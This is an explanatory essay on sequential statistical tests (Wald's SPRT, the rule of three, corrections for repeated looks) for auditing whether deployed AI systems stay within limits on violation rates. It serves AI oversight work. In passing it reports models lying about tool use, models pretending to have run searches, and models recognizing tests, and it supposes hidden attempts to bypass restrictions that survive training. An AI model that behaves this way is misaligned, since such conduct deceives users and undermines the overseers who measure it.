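# Sequential hypothesis testing for compliance with limits on AI behavior rates

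## Why repeated checks of an AI system's behavior need special tests

Sequential hypothesis testing is a branch of statistics for deciding between two claims as observations come in, without fixing the sample size beforehand. Abraham Wald and his colleagues at Columbia University developed early methods for industrial quality control during the Second World War, and medical researchers later adopted them for clinical trials. The same methods can now help a developer, regulator or outside auditor (the overseer) check whether an AI system stays within a limit on how often it does something forbidden, say in no more than 10 of every 100,000 conversations. As graders label some of the incoming conversations and the count of violations grows, the overseer has to decide at some point whether the count shows a breach or just bad luck. The reliability of that decision depends on how many times the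 overseer has already checked the count.

### Why a prohibition turns into a rate

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace the effects one different draw can have when the model works as an agent and its output triggers searches, refunds or code edits. A customer-support agent that gets the same message twice may ask a clarifying question the first time and recommend escalation to a human the second time. A behavior with a probability of one in ten thousand can therefore go unobserved in a long test and then occur for a user who typed nothing unusual.

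Switching off the random draw does not always make a model's answers repeatable. Operators can switch it off by setting the "temperature", which controls how far the draw strays from the most likely tokens, to zero, so that the decoder always takes the top-scoring token. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it sent a Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All thousand responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

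The cause was the load on the server. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Because of rounding, the sum depends on that order. When two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can swap them, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all thousand answers then matched, though in a separate speed test the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. The serving software can also have larger effects. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing only that software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

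Even a model that always answered the same request the same way would have a violation rate, and for compliance this is the more important reason to set limits as rates. Users send millions of different requests that nobody can list in advance, and the model will mishandle some fraction of them. An overseer can measure that fraction. Absolute prohibitions still make sense where a single instance is harmful enough to act on. But if a service has ten million conversations a day, its developer will break a "never" rule about an ordinary failing every day, and the rule wouldn't distinguish a day with 900 violations from a day with 9,000.

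### How often models misbehave in practice

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) reported rates for 20 categories of misbehavior across about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The conversations took place between August 2025 and March 2026 and involved four models of the GPT-5 series.

The researchers wanted to forecast a new model's rates before its release. They took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then graded the reply, using a fixed instruction for each category. After the release they ran the same graders on real traffic and compared. (Real conversations have a further advantage over invented tests, which models often recognize as tests.)

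The rates are per 100,000 assistant replies, and the graders labeled only the final reply in each conversation. Any reply in a conversation could contain a violation, so rates per conversation would be higher, by an amount that depends on how violations cluster. The traffic also excluded business customers, programmers' direct access, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

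| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

"Calculator hacking" is when a model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, which is 21 times the forecast. In a sample of 700,000 replies, roughly what the researchers drew for GPT-5.4, the forecast rate would give 12 instances and the actual rate nearly 250. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real service, and they accept that errors this large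 limit how reliable the method is so far.

Most forecasts were much closer, and forecast and measured rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and model. But the simulation did only about as well overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, and it beat that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories. Rates also changed while a single model was in service, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) make that comparison less reliable. So neither a forecast nor a single check soon after release can replace repeated checks while a model is in service.

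### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose that a contract or a license sets the limit at 10 violations per 100,000 conversations, a rate denoted p0. The null hypothesis, which is the claim the overseer tries to reject with a statistical test, is that the system complies, meaning its true rate is p0 or lower. The overseer sees only a count of violations, never the true rate, so by chance they may falsely declare a breach when the system complies or miss a breach when its true rate is above p0. Alpha is the probability of a false declaration that the overseer is prepared to accept, and beta is the accepted probability of a missed breach.

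To define beta, the overseer must also choose a higher rate, p1, that would be bad enough to be worth catching. A system with a true rate of 10.1 per 100,000 technically breaches the limit, but no practical sample would be large enough to distinguish it from one at 10. From here on, the running example has p1 at 20 per 100,000, alpha at 1% and beta at 10%. Setting alpha below beta assumes that a false accusation does more damage than a missed breach. An overseer of a dangerous behavior might well want beta to be the smaller one.

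Last comes the stopping rule, which fixes when to stop observing and decide. The simplest one is to grade a set number of conversations, n, and count the violations once, at the end. The usual normal approximation gives

n = [ (2.326 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 1.282 × √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0) ]²

where 2.326 and 1.282 are the points that a standard bell curve exceeds 1% and 10% of the time. With p0 = 0.0001 and p1 = 0.0002, n is about 171,000 conversations. In a sample of that size a system exactly at the limit would produce 17 violations on average and a system at twice the limit 34. The cut-off for declaring a breach falls at about 27.

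The approximation slightly underestimates the number of conversations needed, because the distribution of such small counts is skewed. With 171,000 conversations and a cut-off of 27, an exact calculation puts the chance of a false declaration at 1.6%. Raising the cut-off to 28 brings that chance just under 1% but increases the chance of missing a breach at p1 to 12%. Meeting both the 1% and 10% limits takes about 186,000 conversations and a cut-off of 30, though 171,000 is close enough to serve as a baseline for faster methods. The 10% limit applies only to systems with a true rate of p1 or higher. Even the larger test would miss a system with a true rate of 15 per 100,000 about six times in ten.

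### Whether any law sets the number

The limit of 10 per 100,000 is invented. Two official texts come close to setting such a figure, but neither sets a binding limit on how often a deployed AI system may do something forbidden.

The closer of the two is a Chinese national standard for generative AI services, which took effect on November 1, 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks, from incitement to subvert the state to copyright infringement. Its reference method also has testers check that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A catalog entry under the standard's official number, *GB/T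 45654-2025* (2025), lists the standard as "Recommended", and CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

These percentages describe answers to a bank of test questions, many of them meant to provoke bad output, so nobody can convert them into a failure rate in ordinary use. The rule also sets a pass mark without stating error probabilities. The reference method calls for at least 1,000 questions. If a test uses exactly 1,000 and the answers are independent, a model with a true failure rate of 11%, above the permitted 10%, would still pass about one time in six.

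The other text is the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, available in the legal database EUR-Lex. A footnote gives an "indicative" criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation. The manufacturer may use other measures if it can show that they leave no unreasonable risk.

In late 2026, governments were still at the stage of making international declarations and proposals. On November 10, the Dutch government published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement, on Government.nl. Two weeks later, Euronews published *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). On December 1, the Belarusian news site Хартия'97 relayed a Politico report that EU ministers had proposed a global agreement on controlling AI development, in *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности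 ИИ* (2026). These sources don't establish whether the EU's AI Act, US state laws or the Council of Europe's convention on AI contain a numerical rate, so each needs to be checked separately.

### What repeated looks do to the error rate

The 1% in the running example applies only if the overseer checks the data once. At 10,000 graded conversations a day, collecting 171,000 takes seventeen days. Few overseers would wait that long, and if the system is in breach, the breach affects its users in the meantime. Medical trials have a similar problem. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes the ethical difficulty of giving patients a treatment that the accumulated data could already have shown to be inferior. So the overseer checks along the way, and the obvious method is to run the ordinary test on the data collected so far.

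If a system sits exactly at its limit and is tested at the conventional 5% level, the chance of a false declaration is 5% with one look. With five equally spaced looks, and a declaration at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14% for a test that detects departures in either direction, or about 13% for one that detects only an excess. Five looks at separate sets of data would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The real figure is lower because each look reuses the conversations from earlier looks, so a system that passed last time will probably pass again. It is still above 5% because each look also adds new conversations, which may produce a false declaration by chance.

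In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this problem and gave exact results for the binomial case, which covers counts of violations. In 1974 McPherson showed that ten looks at the data raise a nominal 5% false positive rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The rate rises further when software recalculates after every observation, reaching 26.1% in an example from *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, an essay on comparing versions of a web page. A stricter significance level lowers these rates, but repeated looks still inflate them. At the 1% level in the running example, five looks give a false positive rate of about 3%.

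If a system sits exactly at its limit, the chance of falsely accusing it of a violation approaches 100% as the overseer keeps checking. Suppose the overseer checks again each time the total number of conversations has grown a hundredfold. The old conversations then make up only 1% of the data, so the result hardly depends on the earlier ones, and each check is in effect a new test with a new 5% chance of a false accusation. No overseer has unlimited data, but fifty evenly spaced checks already raise the chance of a false accusation to about 32%.

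Under the plan with 186,000 conversations and a cut-off of 30, the overseer can safely stop early at the thirtieth violation, because further conversations cannot lower the count. For a behavior as frequent as calculator hacking, if its rate applied to conversations, that would happen after about 85,000 conversations. The overall chance of error rises when the overseer also applies lower cut-offs to smaller samples and allows a full 1% chance of error at each check.

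The extra errors from repeated checks are all false findings against complying systems. A developer accused on this basis could fairly object, and an overseer who wanted to find a breach could improve the odds just by continuing to check. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, expects this problem to be routine for deployed models, because people query them repeatedly and use their outputs selectively while updates change their behavior. Some statistical remedies divide a single error allowance among a few planned checks. McPherson, for example, calculated that ten checks at 1.07% each keep the total at 5%. Other remedies replace the ordinary test with a running measure of evidence that the overseer can consult after every conversation.

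## Stating a rate limit so that it can be tested

A limit such as "at most 10 per 100,000" can be tested only if the rule-maker also names the behavior, the unit of exposure, the population of requests and the period. Most existing rules on AI lack even the number. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find no quantitative definition of acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI or the voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute. They propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before testing begins, because both are value judgments.

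Aviation provides an example of a fully specified rate limit. Twin-engine airplanes may fly routes far from any airport only if their engines rarely fail. For approval to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* rules generally allow at most 0.02 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. The unit is the engine-hour, the population is the world fleet of one airplane-engine combination, and the period is a rolling 12 months.

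### What to count, and out of what

In practice, the grader's instructions define the AI behavior being measured. For deception and similar misconduct, Williams and colleagues had their graders also read the model's private reasoning. Outsiders usually cannot see that reasoning, so an outside auditor could not check a limit that used the same definition. Some cases remain undecided however good the grader is. *AgentEval* (2026) treats what an agent did and whether the saved evidence can establish it as separate questions. If an agent asks a user for clarification and gets no reply, it may be impossible to say what the agent was obliged to do.

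Whether a service complies with a limit can depend on whether the limit counts replies or conversations. Suppose the limit is 10 violations per 100,000, and a service handles a million conversations averaging five replies each. Graders find 300 violating replies in 200 conversations. The per-reply rate is 300 in 5 million, or 6 per 100,000, which is within the limit. The per-conversation rate is 200 in a million, or 20 per 100,000, which is twice the limit. An operator could lower the per-reply rate further by having the model ask more follow-up questions, since every harmless reply adds to the denominator. Counting by conversation also leaves a loophole, because ten violations in one conversation count the same as one.

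The population matters because a rate is an average over requests, and the operator usually knows best what those requests are. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) simulated 500 invented deployments in which the operator declares the mix of uses and an auditor samples from that mix. By overstating the uses in which the system did well, operators raised their average chance of passing from 2% to 48%. deVadoss suggests a penalty that grows with the gap between the declared mix and the real one. Applying it requires someone other than the operator to see the real traffic.

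A system can meet a limit on average while exceeding it for a small group of users. In another of deVadoss's calculations, the limit is 5%, and the system fails 15% of the time for 1% of users and 2% of the time for everyone else. The overall rate is 2.1%, and an audit of 400 cases passes the system 85% of the time. To check compliance for the small group as well, an audit would need about 31,200 randomly drawn cases. A rule-maker who wants to protect a particular group, such as minors, therefore has to set a limit for that group.

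The period needs a start, an end and a date on which the count closes. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 from the 7th to the 21st day after release, so a burst of violations in the first week would not have counted. The closing date matters when violations are discovered late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that in fraud detection and medicine the true outcome can take days to months to become known.

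### Four readings of the same limit

A limit of 10 per 100,000 conversations can still mean four different things:

- The average since deployment: all violations so far, divided by all conversations so far, stay within the limit.
- The rate at every moment: the probability of a violation never rises above the limit, even briefly.
- The rate in a rolling window: the average over the most recent 30 days, or 12 months, stays within the limit on every day.
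- The rate of each version: the average over the conversations that each version handled stays within the limit.

In this example, a system runs for a year at 5 per 100,000 and then for a 30-day month at 30 per 100,000, with the same traffic every day. The table gives true rates, without the chance variation of actual counts. The last column assumes the rate stays at 30 after the month ends.

| Reading | Rate at the end of the bad month | Verdict | First day over the limit, counted from the rise |
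|---|---|---|---|
| Average since deployment | 6.9 | Complies | 92nd |
| Every moment | 30 | Breach | 1st |
| Rolling 30 days | 30 | Breach | 7th |
| Rolling 12 months | 7.1 | Complies | 74th |
| Each version, if a new one caused the rise | 30 | Breach | 1st |
| Each version, if it never changed | 6.9 | Complies | 92nd |

If the limit applies to the average rate since deployment, an operator can offset a high rate with an earlier low one. After a year at half the limit, the operator can run at three times the limit for three months and still comply, and a longer period of low rates would allow it to exceed the limit for longer. That may be acceptable for a minor nuisance, but it gives little protection to the people who use the service during those months.

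Limiting the rate at every moment gives the most protection but is the hardest to test, because no single moment contains enough data. Suppose the limit is 10 violations per 100,000 conversations and graders label 10,000 conversations a day. A system exactly at the limit averages one violation a day, but has three or more on about 8% of days. A system at 30 per 100,000 averages three a day. One day with three violations is therefore only weak evidence that a system exceeds the limit, so the overseer has to combine data from several days without letting a good year mask a bad month.

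The length of a rolling window determines how bad a short spell can be without breaking the limit. Regulators can also set limits over two periods at once. Under US water-pollution rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, permits for most continuous industrial dischargers set both a daily maximum and a monthly average limit where practicable. One very bad day can then break the daily limit even if the monthly average is within its limit.

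"Average" also needs a definition. The monthly water limit is an average of daily discharges, so busy and quiet days count equally. Suppose that traffic in the AI system's bad month had been ten times higher than before. Averaging the daily rates since deployment would still give 6.9 per 100,000. Dividing all violations by all conversations would give 16.3 per 100,000, which would breach the limit. The second calculation is better if the aim is to limit how many people encounter the behavior.

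### The version, the service or the provider

If the limit applies to a model version, the null hypothesis is that this version, in a fixed configuration and on a fixed population of requests, has a violation probability of at most p0. If the limit applies to the deployed service, the hypothesis covers whatever answered users during the period, including every update and every model to which the provider routed requests. If the limit applies to the provider, the hypothesis covers all of the provider's services together.

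A service can comply with a rate limit while one of its models exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 10 per 100,000, and a provider sends 90% of its traffic to a model with a rate of 3 per 100,000 and 10% to an experimental model with a rate of 60 per 100,000. The service's overall rate is 8.7 per 100,000, which complies, but the experimental model's rate is six times the limit.

A version limit suits approval before release, and it shows the developer what to fix. But each new version brings a new null hypothesis, and a frequently updated version may be replaced before the test ends. At 10,000 graded conversations a day, the 186,000 in the running example take 19 days. A service limit keeps the same null hypothesis through an update, though the old observations may no longer reflect the current rate. The overseer can also test the service without knowing which version gave each answer. deVadoss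 ties the claim of compliance to a fixed configuration, including prompts, tools and memory, and any change to that configuration voids the claim.

Aviation regulators use both. An approval of an airplane's design for long overwater routes must state that it does not authorize flying them. But a regulation reproduced by the repair-station trade association ARSA (2024) requires the airplane and engine makers that hold the approvals to issue service information to airlines, so that the world fleet's shutdown rate stays within the limit. An AI developer that sells its model through other companies could have a similar duty.

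If limits apply only to separate services, a provider can also split a large service into many small ones, each with too little traffic to reveal a breach. A limit on the rate across all the provider's services prevents this.

### Who has to prove what

So far the null hypothesis has been that the system complies, and the overseer has had to disprove it. A rule-maker can also reverse this and treat the system as over the limit until the operator shows otherwise. The manual that US agencies use for checking cleaned-up radioactive sites allows both approaches. Under its Scenario B, surveyors assume that a site meets the release criteria "until proven otherwise", as the EPA Science Advisory Board (2025) puts it, and under Scenario A they assume that it does not. According to EPA's *MARSSIM Revision 2 Volume 2 Appendices* (2026), taking too few samples leads to unnecessary clean-up under Scenario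 A and to the release of contaminated sites under Scenario B.

The data may satisfy neither burden of proof. In the running example, with 186,000 graded conversations, a system exactly at the limit produces 18.6 violations on average. If each side is allowed at most a 1% chance of error, the overseer can declare a breach at 30 or more violations, and the operator can show compliance at 8 or fewer, a result that a system at the limit would produce only about 0.5% of the time. A count from 9 to 29 establishes neither breach nor compliance.

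"No breach declared" is therefore a much weaker result than "compliance shown". A count of 25 means an observed rate of 13.4 per 100,000, which is well above the limit but still too low to declare a breach. An overseer who grades only ten conversations would find no violation 99% of the time, even in a system at ten times the limit. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), on detecting prohibited AI use in academic publishing, notes that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove compliance, nor does rejecting it prove misconduct.

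The case for presuming compliance is strongest when a finding of violation brings a fine or a ban, because someone who accuses a company of breaking a rule should normally have to show that it did. Requiring the operator to show compliance is also hard on good systems. In the running example, a system that violates at 5 per 100,000, half the permitted rate, would fail to show compliance nearly six times in ten. At 2 per 100,000 it would succeed about 99% of the time, so the operator in effect has to aim far below the official limit. A small service might never collect enough conversations to show compliance.

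One reason to make the operator prove compliance is that it holds the logs and often decides how many conversations to grade. If the law presumes compliance, each ungraded conversation makes a breach harder to find. Putting the burden on the operator means that missing data makes compliance harder to show instead. This burden also makes sense when failure would harm people who never agreed to the risk, and before release, when the system has no record that would justify trusting it. In aviation, for example, an applicant relying on service experience alone normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours from the world fleet.

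When operators have to prove compliance, repeated testing favors them because they can keep applying until a bad system passes by chance. In deVadoss's simulations of 24 certification rounds, the system was exactly at the limit in about 30% of rounds. With a new 5% error allowance each round, at least one such system passed in 23% of the simulations. Operators therefore need a cap on their total chance of error, just as overseers do.

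A sensible scheme could require operators to show compliance before release, and overseers to show a breach before imposing a penalty. It would also need a rule for when neither has been shown. The overseer could grade more conversations, restrict the system in the meantime, or let permission expire on a set date. Without such a rule, whatever was happening before continues. Expiry has drawbacks too, since something else has to do the system's work. In some of deVadoss's simulations, switching to a fallback prevents most failures but does more harm overall, because the fallback has such large drawbacks of its own.

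Conversations that graders cannot classify widen the undecided range. If graders find 25 clear violations and 10 unresolved cases, the true count lies between 25 and 35. An overseer trying to show a breach should leave the unresolved cases out of the violation count, and an operator trying to show compliance should count them all as violations.

### Limits too low to test by counting

Suppose graders check n conversations and find no violations. If the true rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

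n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

which statisticians call the rule of three. To show compliance with 10 per 100,000 at 95% confidence, an operator needs about 30,000 conversations without a violation. For a limit of 1 in 10 million the figure is 30 million, or more than eight years at 10,000 graded conversations a day. A single violation raises it to about 47 million. And even a system ten times better than the limit would produce at least one violation in 30 million conversations about a quarter of the time.

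The 95% here means that a system over the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains in the context of self-driving cars. It is not the probability that the system complies. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a car is as safe takes 275 million miles without a fatal event.

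A limit of p0 is too low for compliance to be shown at 95% confidence if graders can label fewer than 3/p0 conversations within the period, even if they find no violations. A gross breach can still be easy to show. Under a limit of 1 in 10 million, two violations in a single planned check of a million conversations would be enough at the 1% level, since a complying system would produce two or more at most 0.5% of the time. For very low limits, the result therefore depends almost entirely on whether compliance or a breach has to be proven.

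Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky requests and then correcting for the oversampling. The overall violation rate is the share of requests that are risky times their violation rate, plus the share of other requests times theirs. Suppose a filter selects 0.1% of conversations and catches every violation. An overall limit of 1 in 10 million then becomes 1 in 10,000 within the selected group, and 30,000 selected conversations without a violation suffice. The service must still handle 30 million conversations for the filter to select that many, so the method reduces the amount of grading but not the time needed to collect the sample. It also assumes that no violations occur outside the group, and checking this by counting would take another 30 million conversations.

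*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) oversamples the model's answers instead. The method alters the model's internal activity to create a similar but less safe version, draws answers from that version, and weights each one by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of harm of around 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers. But each estimate covers only one request, so an overseer still needs a representative set of requests. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and it can miss kinds of harm that the altered version rarely produces.

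Another option is to limit a more frequent precursor to the harm. The engine-shutdown limit does this, because one shutdown rarely causes a crash but shutdowns are common enough to count. If one in a thousand attempts by an AI agent to bypass a restriction led to serious harm, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on attempts would correspond to 1 in 10 million on harm. The weakness is that someone has to measure the one-in-a-thousand ratio, and it can change. For example, a developer might train away the visible attempts and leave the more dangerous, hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues likewise reject safety claims that extrapolate from how often human drivers take over from self-driving cars, though they consider the trend useful for planning.

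Strong evidence from outside the count can also shorten a test. With 90% prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, Zhao and colleagues' conservative method needs 69 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million, but with only 10% prior confidence it needs 476 million. Aviation depends heavily on such evidence. Levy and Perl cite a limit of one failure per billion hours for flight controls, which would take three billion failure-free hours to show by counting. Certification of flight software relies instead on a traceable development process. Nobody can yet trace a language model's behavior to its design this way, so for the rarest and most serious behaviors, an absolute prohibition with an investigation after a single instance is more practical than a rate limit.

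## The sequential probability ratio test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presented the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). For behaviors common enough to count, an overseer can update this test after every conversation without inflating the error rate. The test compares two exact rates, the limit p0 and a worse rate p1. After each graded conversation, the overseer divides the probability of the whole record at p1 by its probability at p0, and stops once that ratio is high or low enough.

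### From a count of violations to a decision

If graders have found k violations in n conversations, the likelihood ratio is

LR = (p1/p0)ᵏ × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Its logarithm is easier to work with because each conversation then simply adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

ln LR = k × ln(p1/p0) + (n − k) × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))

In the running example, with p0 at 10 and p1 at 20 per 100,000, each violation adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to the log-likelihood ratio. Each conversation without a violation subtracts about 0.0001, so one violation offsets roughly 6,900 clean conversations.

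The total starts at zero. The overseer declares a breach when the total reaches ln((1 − beta)/alpha) and compliance when it falls to ln(beta/(1 − alpha)). With alpha at 1% and beta at 10%, these boundaries are ln 90 = 4.50 and ln 0.101 = −2.29. While the total is between them, the overseer grades another conversation. Either declaration ends the test, and any new test has its own 1% chance of falsely declaring a breach.

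In practice the overseer can work out the cut-offs in advance and just count violations:

| Conversations graded | Declare compliance at | Keep grading at | Declare a breach at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | not yet possible | 0 to 7 | 8 or more |
| 25,000 | 0 | 1 to 10 | 11 or more |
| 50,000 | 3 or fewer | 4 to 13 | 14 or more |
| 100,000 | 11 or fewer | 12 to 20 | 21 or more |
| 150,000 | 18 or fewer | 19 to 28 | 29 or more |

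The test can declare compliance after about 22,900 conversations at the earliest, if none contains a violation. It can declare a breach only after at least seven violations, and seven are enough only if they all occur within about the first 3,500 conversations.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, gives a short proof that these boundaries limit the errors. Every sequence of conversations that ends in a declaration of breach is, when the test stops, at least 90 times as probable at p1 as at p0. Adding up all these sequences shows that the total chance of declaring a breach is also at least 90 times as high at p1 as at p0. Since no chance can exceed 1, the chance of a false declaration at p0 is at most 1/90, or 1.1%. The same reasoning in reverse limits the chance of a missed breach at p1 to 10.1%. Because the sum covers every point at which the test could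 stop, the overseer can check after each conversation without further correction.

Those limits are slightly above the intended 1% and 10% because Wald's boundaries assume that the total lands exactly on a boundary. But each violation raises the total by 0.693, so the total usually jumps past 4.50, which statisticians call overshoot. Overshoot lowers the chance of falsely declaring a breach, which here is below 1%. An overseer who wants a strict guarantee on both error rates can move the boundaries out to ln(1/alpha) = 4.61 and ln(beta) = −2.30, which makes the test slightly longer.

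### How long the test takes

The average length of the test follows from Wald's identity. The average total at the end equals the average number of conversations times the average change per conversation. For a system at double the limit, each conversation adds 0.0002 × 0.693 − 0.0001, or about 0.0000386, on average. The total ends near 4.50 nine times in ten and near −2.29 one time in ten, which averages 3.82. Dividing 3.82 by 0.0000386 gives about 99,000 conversations. For a system exactly at the limit, the average change is −0.0000307 and the average final total is −2.22, which gives about 72,500 conversations.

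These figures ignore overshoot. Overshoot hardly affects the average at the limit, because most of those tests end at the lower boundary, which the total approaches in tiny steps. At double the limit, a single violation can push the total past the upper boundary by as much as 0.693, and the true average is between 99,000 and 115,000.

At 10,000 graded conversations a day, the SPRT takes about a week for a system at the limit and 10 to 12 days for one at double the limit. The fixed plan with 186,000 conversations takes 19 days. If the overseer stops at the thirtieth violation, the fixed plan takes about 15 days on average for a system at double the limit.

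Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error probabilities at or below those of an SPRT needs fewer observations on average when the true rate is either of the two hypothesized rates. The course notes call this result unexpectedly strong, since a test might have been expected to save observations under one hypothesis by using more under the other. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the SPRT in many cases needs at least 50% fewer observations on average than a fixed-sample test.

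The theorem requires that the observations be independent and have the same probability of a violation, that each hypothesis specify one exact rate, and that the starting ratio of 1 lie between the two boundaries. Independence will be hard to meet in real traffic. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the error limits can still hold when observations are dependent, but only if the likelihood ratio accounts for the dependence, and the formulas for average length no longer hold. An overseer who adds 0.693 for each of five violations by the same user on the same afternoon is wrongly treating them as independent.

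The test needs few violations, but they are so rare that it takes many conversations to observe them. A system at double the limit produces about 20 violations in 99,000 conversations. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents whose runs can cost up to a dollar each, applies the SPRT to much more frequent failures. One of its examples tests whether an agent still succeeds in 90% of runs or has dropped to 80%, with alpha at 5% and beta at 10%. Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs at either success rate, whereas a fixed sample would need about 100.

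### When the true rate lies in between

Wald and Wolfowitz's result applies only at p0 and p1. If a system's rate is between them, the test can run for a long time. At about 14.4 violations per 100,000, the additions and subtractions cancel out on average, so the total reaches a boundary only by chance. Testing such a system takes about 149,000 conversations on average, before accounting for overshoot, and more than one test in ten would still be undecided after 300,000.

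In the running example, even that average is below the fixed plan's 186,000 conversations. With stricter error probabilities, the SPRT's average can exceed the fixed sample size. If alpha and beta were both 0.1%, the SPRT would need about 688,000 conversations on average for a system at 14.4 per 100,000, while a fixed-sample test would need about 557,000.

Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss therefore asked which test has the smallest average length at its worst rate. Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT is approximately the best when error probabilities are small. It runs two one-sided tests at once, which measure the evidence for a middle rate against p0 and against p1. The overseer declares a breach if the test against p0 finishes first, and compliance if the test against p1 does. With a middle rate of 14.4 and the strict boundaries, the cut-offs for the two declarations converge, and the test has to end by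 about 394,000 conversations. An ordinary SPRT has no maximum length, so an overseer with a limited grading budget needs to decide beforehand what happens if the money runs out while the total is still between the boundaries.

### A breach that usually passes

A system at 13 per 100,000 breaches a limit of 10. But it is below the rate of zero drift, so its total tends downward, and by Wald's approximation the SPRT declares it compliant about 85% of the time. The overseer has an even chance of declaring a breach only when the true rate reaches about 15.5. (This is higher than 14.4 because the total has less far to fall to the lower boundary than to climb to the upper one.)

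Choosing p1 closer to the limit reduces the problem but steeply increases the number of samples needed. The table keeps the limit at 10 per 100,000, alpha at 1% and beta at 10%, and ignores overshoot.

| p1 per 100,000 | Rate with zero drift | Average length at the limit | Average length at p1 | Chance of declaring a system at 13 compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18.2 | 24,700 | 29,500 | 95% |
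| 20 | 14.4 | 72,500 | 99,000 | 85% |
| 15 | 12.3 | 235,000 | 353,000 | 46% |
| 12 | 11.0 | 1.26 million | 2.03 million | 1% |

If p1 is 12, testing a system at that rate would take nearly seven months with 10,000 conversations graded a day, and the provider might well have replaced the system by then.

Every test on a limited sample has this problem, not only the SPRT. The fixed plan with 186,000 conversations also fails to declare a breach about 86% of the time when the true rate is 13 per 100,000. The difference is in how the results are worded. The fixed plan ends with "no breach declared", while crossing the SPRT's lower boundary traditionally means accepting the null hypothesis, which here would be a statement that the system complies. The test doesn't establish this, because beta limits only the chance of passing a system whose rate is p1 or worse. Crossing the lower boundary therefore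 supports only the claim that the rate is below 20 per 100,000.

The test also gives operators an incentive to exceed the limit. An operator that knows p1 is 20 can aim for 13, avoid the expense of getting down to 10, and still expect to pass most tests. Its users then encounter 30% more violations than the rule permits. Keeping p1 secret would only partly help, because operators could infer it from past decisions. Secrecy would also prevent the public from knowing what the limit means in practice.

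It is better for the rule to state both numbers. Levy and Perl compare an acceptable failure rate for AI to a speed limit, which doesn't guarantee that everyone who obeys it is safe. By setting a speed limit, society implicitly accepts some accidents, and they consider it more honest to choose the AI figure explicitly. Their argument concerns the limit itself, but it applies equally to p1, which determines how large a breach has to be before an overseer will reliably act on it. An engineer who picks p1 to fit the grading budget is in effect setting the tolerance for everyone.

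A rule-maker who finds this tolerance unacceptable can choose test rates on either side of the limit. For example, the legal limit could stay at 10 per 100,000 while the overseer tests a rate of 7 against a rate of 14. Systems moderately over the limit would then fail more often, but a system exactly at 10 would have a nearly one in three chance of being falsely accused. That might be acceptable if the only consequence is more grading, but probably not if it is a fine.

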